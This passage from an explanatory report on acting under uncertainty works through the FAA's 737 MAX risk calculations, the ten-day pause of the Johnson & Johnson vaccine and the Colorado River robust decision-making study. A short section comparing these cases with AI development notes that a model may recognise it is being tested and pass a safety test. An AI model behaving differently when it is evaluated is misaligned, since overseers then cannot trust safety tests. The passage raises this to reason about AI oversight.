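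But the Lion Air pilots had not seen the emergency directive, and the FAA's 1% figure applied to pilots who had. Using the figures above, a probability of 64% justified grounding unless the directive had cut the higher failure rate from 50% to below about 28%. If the initial probability is 1% instead of 5%, the updated probability is only 25%, and grounding is not justified even if the directive had no effect. So the December decision was less obviously wrong than it looks after a second crash.

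A rate estimated from one crash is also very uncertain. One crash in about half a million flight hours is 2 per million hours, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 11. Even so, the FAA's lifetime estimate implies an average rate of 0.036 per million hours, which is below that interval.

A second FAA figure was much closer to the actual crash record. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that an analysis made between the two crashes put the risk at 2.68 deaths per million flight hours. If that were the crash rate for every flight, the FAA should have expected nearly two crashes in the seven months before the fix, not 0.024. The two results must describe different flights or use different inputs. The method lets analysts calculate the hourly risk for flights that are more dangerous than average, which may explain the difference.

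### A wrong input

The assumption about crews best explains the underreaction. Pilots who know the runaway stabilizer procedure may still fail to recognise that they need it. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that a failed sensor gave pilots very different cues from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer. Boeing's own safety review board had listed some of the complications on 15 November, including a stall warning that shakes the control column, heavier controls and a message that the airspeed readings disagreed. The directive did not name MCAS or require any training on it, and Endsley judged the directive clearly insufficient to prevent a second accident.

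There is also a mathematical problem with entering a single "best estimate". Suppose that the FAA was 80% confident that 1% of crews would fail, but thought there was a 20% chance that half of them would. The average failure rate is then

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%,

which means about 160 crashes over the life of the fleet. Using only the most likely rate gives 15. If all crews lack the same information, many of them will probably make the same mistake, and a larger fleet will not average the error away.

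The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA had no explicit guidance on how uncertainty in TARAM's results should affect decisions. The 2025 draft recommends repeating the calculation with high and low values, especially for human reliability. It also warns analysts not to choose pessimistic inputs just to be safe. That is sound advice for comparing many small faults, but after a crash the high value needs serious attention because it may be the true one.

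The form's figure of 2,920.9 deaths has five significant digits, yet it would have doubled if the assumed share of crews that fail had been 2% instead of 1%. The FAA could have learned far more from a modest test than from further arithmetic. Suppose 20 ordinary airline crews had faced an unexpected MCAS fault in a simulator. If 1% of crews fail, all 20 would recover in about 82% of such tests. If 28% fail, all 20 would recover in about one test in 700.

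The test would have to be independent. The Senate Commerce Committee later found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

### A wrong threshold

The FAA's risk estimates were far above its guidelines for an uncorrected fault. The hourly risk was about 27 times the guideline of one death per 10 million flight hours. The draft handbook sets the guideline for total deaths at 3, and the FAA estimated almost 3,000. These guidelines help decide whether an aircraft needs a fix, and the FAA had already decided that the MAX did. The dispute was over whether it could keep flying until it was fixed.

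The 2025 draft has separate guidelines for that period, which allow up to 3 expected deaths before the fix, or 1 if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger flight. The rough estimate of 5 deaths in seven months exceeds both limits. Under the draft, if the risk is above one death per million flight hours, officials should consider urgent action and should minimise passenger flights as far as practical. The draft rules out carrying passengers only above ten per million. A risk of 2.68 per million is therefore a reason for urgency but does not require a grounding.

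If the 2018 limits were similar, the threshold for grounding may have been too high. That is still the weaker explanation for the continued flights, because they would have been reasonable on the cost figures above if 99% of crews really had recovered. With a 50% failure rate, the hourly risk would also have been far higher and might have crossed even a lenient threshold.

### Information withheld by Boeing

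In late 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots recognise and react to a runaway stabilizer within four seconds. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but could find no record of telling the FAA.

A crew is 50 times as likely to fail a single test if half of all crews would fail it than if 1% would. The ratio would be smaller if Boeing had run many tests and recorded only the most worrying one. Either way, the result should have prompted more tests. The FAA had not seen the result, so it could not act on it.

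Boeing's silence only partly explains why flights continued. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* reports that FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash. The agency began asking Boeing detailed questions about it in January 2019, a month after calculating the risk. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later told the committee's staff that what the agency learned after the crash, including the software's reliance on one sensor, had not seriously concerned him because the design relied on pilots to intervene. Hearing that one test pilot had been slow to respond might not have changed his mind.

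### The FAA's defence and its critics

Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator after the crashes, defended the agency at a hearing in December 2019. According to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019), Dickson said the FAA had believed the emergency directive was sufficient. He also told the committee that the root cause of the Lion Air crash had been unknown, and that better maintenance or a better crew response would have prevented it. He cited other accidents, such as the loss of Air France flight 447, after which regulators had not grounded the aircraft type because they lacked data.

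The committee's staff reply that the FAA already knew enough about the cause. In a later written answer, Dickson acknowledged that by the time the FAA issued the directive, it had decided MCAS needed a design change. Maintenance and crew performance also contributed to the crash, but that is a poor argument for continuing flights, since other airlines would also have imperfect maintenance and surprised pilots. The FAA called the Lion Air crash a "one-off" in a briefing to the committee's leaders on 14 February, less than a month before the second crash.

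The FAA seems to have followed its procedures. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports that the Transportation Department's Inspector General found the agency's steps after the crashes consistent with its risk assessment process. AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves statement* quotes two senior Republicans on the House committee, who said that officials had followed the certification process but that its assumptions needed re-evaluation. They largely agreed on this with the Democratic staff, who considered it alarming that an aircraft could comply with the rules and crash twice.

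### Three days in March

After the second crash, the FAA again said it lacked data. On 12 March its acting head, Dan Elwell, said the agency's review showed "no systemic performance issues" and that no other authority had supplied data that would justify a grounding. FLYING, an aviation magazine, reports that FAA engineers had noticed similarities between the crashes and urged an immediate grounding, but that their superiors overruled them.

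The FAA had some reason to hesitate. AVweb, another aviation publication, quotes the Inspector General's finding that the first flight data, which arrived on 11 March, were too coarse to compare with the Lion Air data. Early information about the aircraft's configuration also suggested that MCAS might not have been involved. On 13 March, Boeing showed the FAA that the two flight paths were similar. Investigators had also found a part from the wing flaps in the retracted position, and MCAS operates only when the flaps are retracted. Bahrami then recommended that Elwell ground the fleet.

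But the second crash was evidence of a serious flaw in MCAS even before anyone knew its cause. Suppose that ordinary causes would destroy a MAX in a period of that length 2% of the time, and that a serious flaw in MCAS would do so 40% of the time. The crash then multiplies the odds of a serious flaw by 20, which raises its probability from, say, 25% to 87%. If the early information about the aircraft's configuration was four times as likely without a serious flaw as with one, the probability falls to about 63%.

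On the earlier figures, grounding all 387 aircraft for three days would have cost about $12 million, which is worthwhile if it prevents at least 1.2 deaths. With a 63% chance that half of crews fail, it would have prevented about two deaths on average. The FAA could also have lifted the order as soon as better data showed the aircraft were safe.

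## The Johnson & Johnson vaccine, 2021: a ten-day pause

On 13 April 2021, US regulators recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine because six women had developed a rare clotting disorder after receiving it. About 6.8 million doses had been given by then. The regulators investigated during the pause and lifted it ten days later. The FAA, by contrast, had let the 737 MAX keep flying while it investigated a crash that killed 189 people.

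The vaccine, from the company's Janssen division, required only one dose and kept in an ordinary refrigerator. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised it on 27 February. The six women, aged 18 to 48, each had a clot in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. One died. Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, explained that the pause would give experts time to review the cases and doctors time to learn how to treat them. Heparin, the usual drug for clots, could be dangerous in this disorder, and four of the six women had received it.

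### Observed and expected cases

Some people get clots in the brain without any vaccine. An *observed-versus-expected analysis* estimates how many such cases would have occurred anyway:

expected cases = people vaccinated × time observed × background rate.

Shimabukuro (2021), in *Reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after Janssen COVID-19 vaccine*, did this calculation for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Women aged 20 to 50 had received 1,402,712 doses over 41 days. CDC did not yet know when each woman had her injection, so it assumed an average of half that period, or 5.6% of a year. At a background rate of 1 clot per 100,000 people a year,

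1,402,712 × 0.056 × 1/100,000 = 0.79.

Six cases is 7.6 times that number. Published background rates ranged from 0.5 to 2 per 100,000, which gives ratios from 15.2 down to 3.8.

The lowest ratio is not overwhelming evidence. If 1.58 cases were expected, chance alone would produce six or more about 0.6% of the time. A system that monitors 200 combinations of illness and age group should produce roughly one result that extreme even if the vaccine is harmless. One of the six women was 18, too young for the age group in the calculation. Excluding her lowers the ratio to 3.2, but any case that doctors had not reported would raise it.

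### Why the low platelets mattered

The calculation counted every clot in the brain's veins, but all six women also had low platelets, which is very unusual with such clots. Hovi, Palmu and colleagues (2023), in *Incidence of sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia*, measured how often the two occur together. They searched the hospital records of all 5.5 million people in Finland and checked the radiology reports and platelet counts. The next table applies their rates for unvaccinated people to CDC's 1.4 million doses, with the same average of 20.5 days of observation.

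| Type of case | Finnish rate per million people in 28 days | Expected cases | Observed cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any clot in the brain's veins | 1.28 | 1.3 | 6 | 4.6 |
| The same clot with low platelets | 0.18 | 0.18 | 6 | 32 |

Six or more cases would occur by chance about once in 400 times on the first row and about once in 20 million on the second. Even the second row probably understates the signal, because Hovi and colleagues found no unvaccinated woman aged 16 to 54 with the combination.

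These rates came too late for the 2021 decision. CDC's *Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) Summary Report* (2021) for 14 April says there were too few data to estimate a background rate for the combination in young women. But CDC could compare vaccines. The same reporting system had received three reports of clots in the brain's veins, all with normal platelets, after 182 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines. At the Janssen rate, it would have received about 160 reports of such clots with low platelets. People in Europe had already developed the same disorder after receiving AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses a similar modified virus. Five of the six American women also tested positive for an antibody typical of a known reaction to heparin, and the sixth was not tested.

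A single ordinary clot would have shown very little. *Vascular thrombosis after single dose Ad26.COV2.S vaccine in healthcare workers*, a South African study of the Janssen vaccine, found one woman in her thirties with a clot in the brain's veins and normal platelets. That one case was 2.8 times the expected number (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 15.4).

### What the ten days added

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel of outside experts that advises CDC, met on 14 April and decided it needed more information. CDC alerted doctors, collected medical records and widened its search to clots elsewhere in the body. By 21 April, physicians had confirmed 15 cases in 7.98 million doses, and three of the women had died.

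The reported rate had doubled, from 0.9 to 1.9 per million doses. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, report rates of 7.0 per million doses for women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 for older women. The highest rate, 11.8, was among women in their thirties, but it is based on seven cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 24. Nobody had reported a case in a man since the vaccine's authorisation, though one had occurred in a clinical trial.

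Yet the committee became more willing to resume. CDC's *Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) Summary Report* (2021) for 23 April records that Grace Lee, a member who also co-chaired the vaccine safety group, had worried that a nationwide search would turn up hundreds more cases. It had not, and Lee said she would have made a different decision a week earlier.

A separate database of health records covered 142,000 Janssen doses and contained no cases. At a rate of 1.9 cases per million doses, there was a 76% chance that it would contain none, so the absence of cases could not show whether the reported risk was real. It was better evidence against a much larger risk. If doctors had been reporting only one case in twenty, the database should have contained about five, or somewhat fewer because some people had only just been vaccinated.

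### Risks and benefits by age and sex

The committee compared the expected clotting cases with the harm from COVID-19 that the vaccine would prevent in one month. MacNeil and colleagues published these figures per million doses:

| Group | Clotting cases expected | Hospital admissions prevented | Intensive care admissions prevented | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–49 | 7 | 297 | 56 | 6 |
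| Women 50 and over | 1 | 2,454 | 661 | 394 |
| Men 18–49 | 1 | 272 | 51 | 6 |
| Men 50 and over | 0 | 2,821 | 760 | 471 |

The figures shown at the meeting were about twice as high for women under 50, with 12 deaths prevented and 13 clotting cases, but the balance between risk and benefit was nearly the same.

The benefits and risks were closest for women under 50. Three of the 15 patients had died, so seven cases per million imply about 1.4 deaths, compared with six prevented. But the table compares the vaccine with no vaccine, and one committee member objected that Americans had alternatives without this risk. If a woman under 50 could get equally good protection from another vaccine within a week, waiting would lead to about 1.4 deaths per million, which is no worse than the clotting risk. For intensive care admissions, the wait would have to be no longer than about three days to be no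 worse than the clotting risk, because 12 of the 15 patients needed intensive care.

CDC also modelled the whole population over six months. Resuming vaccination for all adults at half the earlier pace would prevent 586 to 1,435 deaths and cause about 26 clotting cases. Resuming only for people aged 50 and over would cause two cases but prevent only 54 to 257 deaths, partly because vaccinating younger adults also slows the spread of the virus. Health departments said they relied on the single-dose vaccine to reach homeless and homebound people.

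On 23 April the committee voted 10 to 4 to recommend the vaccine again for all adults, with a warning about clots. The four who voted no wanted stronger language about the risk to women under 50.

In July the committee considered further side effects, including Guillain-Barré syndrome, the disorder linked to the 1976 swine flu vaccine, and kept its recommendation, as Rosenblum, Hadler and colleagues (2021) report in *Use of COVID-19 Vaccines After Reports of Adverse Events Among Adult Recipients*. In December it advised adults to choose an mRNA vaccine over Janssen's, as Oliver, Wallace and colleagues (2022) explain in *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*. In May 2022 the FDA limited Janssen's vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another.

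The riskier Johnson & Johnson vaccine became much less useful once mRNA vaccines were plentiful, so the later restrictions don't show that resuming in April was a mistake. But the committee could have prepared for that change. When committee member Sharon Frey asked in April what would trigger another review, the answer was close monitoring, with no numerical threshold.

### The effect on public confidence

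According to MacNeil and colleagues, willingness to take the Janssen vaccine fell from 49% before the pause to 19% by 19 April. Early polls gave mixed evidence on whether the doubts had spread to other vaccines. In one poll, 40% of respondents said they were more likely to get vaccinated than a month earlier, and 36% reported no change. In a survey by the pharmacy chain CVS Health, about half of unvaccinated respondents said they had become less likely to accept any brand. The CVS result matters more because only unvaccinated people still had to decide whether to get a first dose.

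*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* used two large internet surveys of US adults to track hesitancy before, during and after the pause. The hesitant share of unvaccinated people was rising before the pause, kept rising during it and then levelled off. The study concludes that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination. But the trend is hard to interpret, because the hesitant share rises whenever willing people get vaccinated and leave the group. People put off by the pause were reluctant about every vaccine, not only Janssen's.

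Mishra and Dexter (2024) tried to isolate the effect in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause* by asking people how they would have felt in other circumstances. The reliability of the answers depends on how accurately people can guess their own reactions. The survey also found gaps in the public's understanding of CDC's messages.

Europe offered a better comparison, because some countries paused the AstraZeneca vaccine in mid-March and others did not. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* compared the change in uptake in the two groups of countries (a difference-in-differences design). It found no significant difference, either for all vaccines together or for AstraZeneca's alone. This result is more relevant to a regulator, who can decide whether to pause but cannot prevent news of the clots. The study may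 still have missed some loss of trust, because where vaccine was scarce, a dose that one person refused could go to the next in the queue without lowering uptake.

### When a short pause is worth its cost

At the 23 April meeting, Matthew Daley, another committee member, asked whether the pause had achieved its purpose. Shimabukuro replied that CDC would have investigated the cases anyway, although the pause had focused the effort. The alert to doctors did not strictly require a pause either. The alert seems to have worked, since every patient known to have received heparin had entered hospital before CDC sent it.

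The case for pausing is that nobody can undo an injection, whereas a person who waits can use whatever the investigation finds. In the threshold formula, C is then only the cost of the delay, because people can still have the vaccine afterwards. The benefit B counts only if the danger comes to light in time. If the chance of that is r, a pause is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds

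p* = C / (C + rB).

If the true clotting risk were 20 times the reported one, vaccinating a million women under 50 would cause 140 cases and about 28 deaths while preventing six deaths, so B is 22. A ten-day delay loses a third of the month's benefit, so C is 2. If the investigation is certain to reveal the danger, the threshold is 2/24, or about 8%. If it has a one-in-five chance of doing so, the threshold is about 31%. If nothing can be learned, the pause only postpones the same decision.

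Among women over 50, by contrast, even a risk 20 times as high would cause about four deaths per million, far fewer than the 394 that vaccination would prevent. For every million people of all ages who would have received the vaccine in those ten days, the pause prevented at most about two clotting cases at the reported rate. If those million people had all waited ten days with no other vaccine, about 75 would have died because of the delay, nearly all of them over 50. The actual number was lower because many could get an mRNA vaccine, but Lee acknowledged that the pause had probably led to deaths.

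Pausing the vaccine only for people under 50 would therefore have done much less harm, and on 13 April every known patient was under 50. Officials had some reason to avoid this. Two cases in older women came to light during the pause, and clinics with an age limit would have needed a second vaccine on hand. These are good reasons for caution, but they seem weak compared with the harm a narrower pause would have avoided.

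### Where AI differs

Other manufacturers' vaccines reduced the harm from the pause, because people could take those instead. In AI development, competitors usually make a pause less worthwhile. They reduce B, as with Anthropic's six-week delay, and raise C, because the company that pauses falls behind. This matters less when the danger comes from the company's own systems, as with OpenAI's leaky test environment. Stopping that test would have removed the danger whatever other companies did.

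Evidence also kept arriving after vaccinations stopped, because symptoms began 6 to 15 days after an injection. A developer that halts a test gets little new evidence beyond what it can still find in its logs. Doctors can use a scan and a platelet count to establish whether a patient has the disorder, but a model that passes a safety test may have recognised that it was being tested. Both problems lower r, so an AI pause needs a stronger initial suspicion or a better plan for what to investigate.

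AI developers also have no equivalent of Finland's hospital register, but they could build a partial one by testing older models and logging every alert. Six instances of a behaviour that older models almost never show would then be much stronger evidence than a hundred alerts of a familiar kind.

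## The Colorado River: robust decision making

The calculations for the earlier cases all needed a probability, such as the chance of a pandemic or the share of pilots who would fail to recover. Robust decision making (RDM) postpones estimating probabilities until simulations have shown the conditions under which a plan fails. Officials can then discuss how seriously to take those conditions and how to protect the plan against them. The aim is a plan that does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

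A well-documented example is the *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study*, which lasted from January 2010 to December 2012. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the river's largest dams, conducted it with the seven states that share the water. *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (Groves, Fischbach and colleagues, 2013) describes the RDM methods that RAND contributed.

The river is overcommitted. According to American Rivers' *report confronts tough choices for the future of the Colorado River* (2021), the agreements that divide the water assume a flow of about 17 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres), but over the past century the river carried only about 15 million. The next fifty years might resemble that century, the longer and more variable record that researchers have reconstructed from tree rings, or the drier climate in many projections.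 Nobody had probabilities for these futures that all seven states would accept.

### Goals, options and futures

An RDM study starts with what people want, what they can do and what they don't know. For the Colorado, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study Technical Report G* (2012) lists about 100 measures of success, covering water deliveries, electricity, flood control, water quality, recreation and wildlife. For the main ones, the agency and outside experts agreed on a threshold that counts as failure. Two of these failures matter most here:

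- **A Lee Ferry deficit.** Lee Ferry is the dividing point between the Upper Basin (mainly Colorado, Utah, Wyoming and New Mexico) and the Lower Basin (mainly Arizona, California and Nevada). There is a deficit if less than 75 million acre-feet passes it in ten years, which could force the upper states to cut their own use.
- **Lake Mead below 1,000 feet above sea level.** At that level, the lower of the intakes that then supplied Las Vegas could no longer pump.

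Members of the public and interested groups submitted about 160 ideas for closing the gap between supply and demand, including conservation, desalination, wastewater reuse and a pipeline from the Missouri basin. The agency merged similar ideas and rated the resulting options on 17 criteria, such as cost, legal obstacles and energy use.

It then combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two assumptions about how dam operators would run the two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, after 2026.

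| Source of the flow sequences | Sequences | Futures |
|---|---|---|
| The past century | 103 | 1,236 |
| Nearly 1,250 years of reconstructed flows | 1,244 | 14,928 |
| A blend of both records | 500 | 6,000 |
| Climate models | 112 | 1,344 |
| Total | 1,959 | 23,508 |

A computer model simulated each future in monthly steps until 2060, with 12 reservoirs and more than 400 water users. Without new measures, Lake Mead fell below 1,000 feet at least once in 13% of futures between 2012 and 2026, and in 40% between 2041 and 2060. The share of futures with a Lee Ferry deficit rose from 2% to 16%.

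### Searching for the conditions of failure

Knowing that a plan fails in 16% of futures doesn't tell anyone what to watch for. *Scenario discovery* is a search for a short description of the futures in which the plan fails. Suppose a town tests its water plan against five levels of river flow and four rates of growth in demand, which makes 20 futures:

| River flow, % of normal | No growth | 10% growth | 20% growth | 30% growth |
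|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | works | fails | fails | fails |
| 90 | works | fails | fails | fails |
| 100 | works | works | works | fails |
| 110 | works | works | works | works |
| 120 | works | works | works | works |

The plan fails in seven futures. Analysts judge a description of these failures by its coverage and density. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that fit the description, and *density* is the share of futures fitting the description in which the plan fails. "Demand grows by at least 10%" covers all seven failures but also fits eight futures in which the plan works, so its density is only 47%. "Flow is 90% of normal or less" covers six of the seven, with a density of 75%. Combining the two conditions still covers six failures and raises the density to 100%. Requiring growth of at least 20% as well as low flow would reduce coverage to four of seven without improving the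 density.

Nobody can do this by eye with thousands of futures and a dozen uncertain factors. A common algorithm starts with all the futures and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off the edge, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the rest. The analyst decides when to stop, balancing coverage against density and keeping the description short enough to be useful.

For the Lee Ferry deficit, the search produced two conditions: the average flow from 2012 to 2060 is below 13.8 million acre-feet a year, and the driest eight-year period averages below 11.2 million. Across the whole period, 19% of futures had a deficit. The description had 85% coverage and 87% density, so out of 1,000 futures, it would fit about 186, and about 162 of those would have a deficit. Only about 28 of the other 814 would have one. The description leaves out demand growth and the rules for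 running the reservoirs because they made little difference to this failure.

Lake Mead was far more vulnerable. The conditions for that failure were an average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million, so a river only slightly drier than in the past century could be enough to cause it.

### Comparing four portfolios

The agency grouped the options into four portfolios. Portfolio A was the broadest. B favoured reliable sources of water, C favoured options that use little energy and do less environmental harm, and D contained only the options in both B and C. The table gives the results for 2041 to 2060.

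| | No new measures | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures with a Lee Ferry deficit | 16% | 4–5% | 9–11% | 4–5% | 9–11% |
| Years with Lake Mead below 1,000 feet | 19% | 3% | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| Years with too few days fit for boating | 30% | 14% | 16% | 17% | 19% |
| Most water the portfolio could add or save by 2060, million acre-feet a year | none | 6.3 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 4.0 |

A and C did well at Lee Ferry because both include a "water bank", in which the upper states store conserved water to meet their obligations downstream. B did better than C for Lake Mead because it includes more desalination, but B also uses more energy. C depends more on people's willingness to conserve and reuse water. All four made floods below Hoover Dam slightly more frequent, since fuller reservoirs have less room for a sudden inflow. The Bureau of Reclamation didn't choose one of the four, because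 the choice depends on how much each state values cheap water, reliable water and a healthy river.

How failures are counted also affects how good a portfolio looks. With portfolio A, the share of futures with a Lower Basin shortage of more than 1.5 million acre-feet over five years fell from 87% to 61%, while the share of *years* with such a shortage fell from 59% to 23%. The first measure counts a future as one failure whether it has one bad year or twenty, so it leaves out much of the benefit.

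Repeating the search with portfolio A in place showed how much more drought the river system could withstand. A Lee Ferry deficit now typically required both an average flow below 13.2 million acre-feet and an eight-year drought with flow below 10 million. These thresholds are more useful to a water manager than a percentage because the manager can compare them with the river's actual flow.

### Revising the plan with triggers

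Building everything in portfolio A as soon as possible would cost nearly $8 billion a year once complete, and in a wet future much of it would be unnecessary. The last step of RDM is therefore to make the plan adaptive. An *adaptive plan* starts some measures now and others only if a trigger occurs. Water planners often call this trigger a signpost.

The conditions from scenario discovery can't serve as triggers, because nobody will know the average flow from 2012 to 2060 until 2060. The agency instead looked for measurements that tend to precede a failure by several years. A Lake Mead level of 1,040 feet combined with a five-year average flow of 13.35 million acre-feet gave three years' warning of the lake falling below 1,000 feet. A Lake Powell level of 3,490 feet combined with an average flow of 12.39 million acre-feet gave five years' warning of a Lee Ferry deficit. The agency found no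 useful early sign of shortages in the Upper Basin, because flows there vary too much from year to year.

When a trigger was met in the simulation, the model added as many as four new projects that year, which stayed in place afterwards. Depending on the portfolio, the median cost in 2060 was $2.5 to $3.5 billion a year if flows resembled those of the past century, and $3.6 to $5.8 billion if they followed the climate models' projections.

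An early trigger leads to needless projects, and a late one leaves planners too little time to build. Suppose 20 out of 100 futures will bring a serious shortage, and planners can set the trigger at a high, middle or low reservoir level. They lose 1 unit on a needless project. In the table, they lose either 5 or 10 units more in a shortage that the trigger misses or signals too late than in one they prepared for.

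| Trigger level | Shortages signalled in time | Needless projects | Total loss if a missed shortage loses 5 | Total loss if it loses 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 45 | 50 |
| Middle | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 36 | 56 |
| Low | 10 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 54 | 104 |

The high trigger is best if a missed shortage loses more than 8 units, and the low one is best only if that loss is less than 2. So the right trigger depends on the relative size of the two errors, as the threshold for acting did in the formula C/(C + B).

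Robinson and Herman (2018), in *A framework for testing dynamic classification of vulnerable scenarios*, measured both errors for 91 rivers, mostly in the western United States. For each river they took 97 projections of flow and counted the tenth that were driest at the end of the century as dangerous. They set the trigger at the flow below which at least 60% of the projections would turn out to be dangerous. Then they left out each projection in turn, set the trigger using the other 96, and checked whether it classified the omitted one correctly.

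Early in the century, the triggers missed about 80% of the dangerous projections, and for many rivers they still missed more than half in 2050. They gave false alarms for at most about 10% of the safe projections. Robinson and Herman conclude that an alarm is reliable enough to act on, but this overstates its reliability when the false alarm rate is near 10%. With 100 dangerous projections out of 1,000, that rate would produce 90 false alarms. Even if the trigger caught all 100 dangerous projections, nearly half of its alarms would be false.

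The Colorado triggers had to signal a failure only three to five years ahead, which made the task easier. They also benefited from the simulation's assumption that planning and permitting for every option would start in 2013, so that each was ready at the earliest possible date. The agency admitted that this was unrealistic, and a trigger is of little use if the response takes another 15 years to build.

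### What happened after 2012

The study's clearest practical result was a list of what to do first. In almost every future and in all four portfolios, water conservation by cities and industry was needed soon after it became available. Farm conservation was also needed early if flows were low, while seawater desalination could usually wait until a trigger condition was met. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) likewise lists urban and agricultural conservation among the options that consistently helped.

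It is hard to say how much the study changed. Kay Brothers, one of its managers, said in Circle of Blue's *Major Federal Study Sets Foundation for Colorado River Basin’s Future* that "the study gave us the tools". But desert cities had good reasons to save water anyway, and there is no similar basin without a study to compare against. *Looking back on looking forward*, a European Environment Agency review of research on scenarios, warns that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if they lack support from the people involved or don't fit into the organisations meant to use them.

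The reservoirs kept falling, and by about 2020 they were half full. The Water Desk's *The Colorado River is awash in data vital to its management* quotes a researcher who called the balance between supply and use "delicate" at best. Lake Mead fell below 1,075 feet in 2021, and in July 2022 it reached about 1,040 feet, its lowest level since it first filled in the 1930s. In the 2012 study, a lake level below 1,075 feet combined with a five-year average flow below 13.51 million acre-feet was the warning of a large Lower Basin shortage within three years. Both conditions were met in 2021.

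The river also had real triggers. Under rules from 2007, the federal government must cut deliveries to the Lower Basin when it forecasts that Lake Mead will start the next year below 1,075 feet, with larger cuts at 1,050 and 1,025 feet. The trigger worked as designed in August 2021, when the government declared the first official shortage, but the response was too weak. In the simulations, the scheduled cuts rose from about 400,000 to 600,000 acre-feet a year, and 600,000 is only 8% of the Lower Basin's basic share of 7.5 million. A 2021 white paper, summarised by American Rivers, recommended that the Lower Basin get used to about 6 million, a cut more than twice as large. An adaptive plan can therefore still produce an underreaction if the trigger is well set but the agreed response is too small.

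The 2007 rules run only until 2026, and the Bureau of Reclamation has used methods for deep uncertainty in planning what replaces them. It offered states, tribes and other groups an online tool for designing reservoir operating rules and testing them against a wide range of flows. In 2012, the operating rules were one of the uncertainties, with just two versions. Testing them as the plan, as happens now, is a better use of the method because governments can choose the rules, unlike the rainfall. One proposal is to include signposts in the new rules that would require the parties to reconsider them. Simulations can show how much water each state would get under each rule, but the states still have to agree on how much each gives up.

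### Do such tools improve decisions?

The best direct evidence comes from an experiment by Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. Participants had to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, given several goals and a very uncertain future. They all used a computer tool to explore a large set of strategies, but the tool presented the uncertainty to some as scenarios and to others as a forecast. The forecast version gave best-estimate probabilities, according to Columbia Climate School's project description, also titled *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*.

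Both groups explored the strategies in much the same way, but people who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to pick a strategy that did well across the full range of uncertainty. They seem to have done so mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

So the way a tool presents uncertainty can change the decision, but it is harder to establish whether the change is an improvement. Extra attention to worst cases helps people who would otherwise ignore them, but it can also lead people to overreact by paying heavily for protection against very unlikely futures. The fishery was hypothetical, so the result may not carry over to officials with budgets and voters. Several of the researchers, including Lempert, helped develop or apply RDM, so a replication by people with no stake in the method would be valuable.

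There is little other evidence. Phadnis (2017) searched the literature and found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgment, all of them with students. Two tested its effect on confidence and came to opposite conclusions. In the third, scenarios made participants less sensitive to how a problem was worded, and participants rated their own decisions as better. Phadnis also mentions a field study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster, but growing companies may have more money to spend on planning.

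### Hidden probabilities

RDM's users say that it doesn't need agreed probabilities, and critics reply that the choice of futures brings them in unannounced. The Colorado figures support the critics. In 2060, about 1% of the futures based on the past century or on the reconstructed record had a Lee Ferry deficit. The figure was 2% to 8% for the blended record and 17% to 25% for the climate models. Using the midpoints of those ranges, the overall share depends on the weights:

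- If every future counts once, about 3% have a deficit, because nearly two thirds of the futures come from the reconstructed record.
- If the four sources count equally, the share is 7%. The agency used equal weights when it reported how often the system failed.
- If the climate models get 60% of the weight and the other sources share the rest, it is about 14%.

Equal weights are also a judgment about probability. The Bureau of Reclamation warned readers not to treat its percentages as probabilities, but a table that shows failures falling from 16% to 4% encourages them to do so.

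The conditions that lead to failure are less affected by this problem. The agency repeated the search with other weights, and the conditions changed only modestly. This is plausible, because a very dry river causes a deficit whether dry futures make up a twentieth of the sample or half of it. Once analysts have found the conditions, people can ask how probable they must be to justify a measure. Suppose a project wastes $1 billion if the river stays wet and saves $4 billion if it turns dry. The project is worthwhile if the probability of a dry river is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Someone who puts that probability at 30% and someone who puts it at 60% can both support the project without settling their disagreement. If one of them puts it at 10%, they still have to argue, but they know the decision depends on the probability of a dry river.

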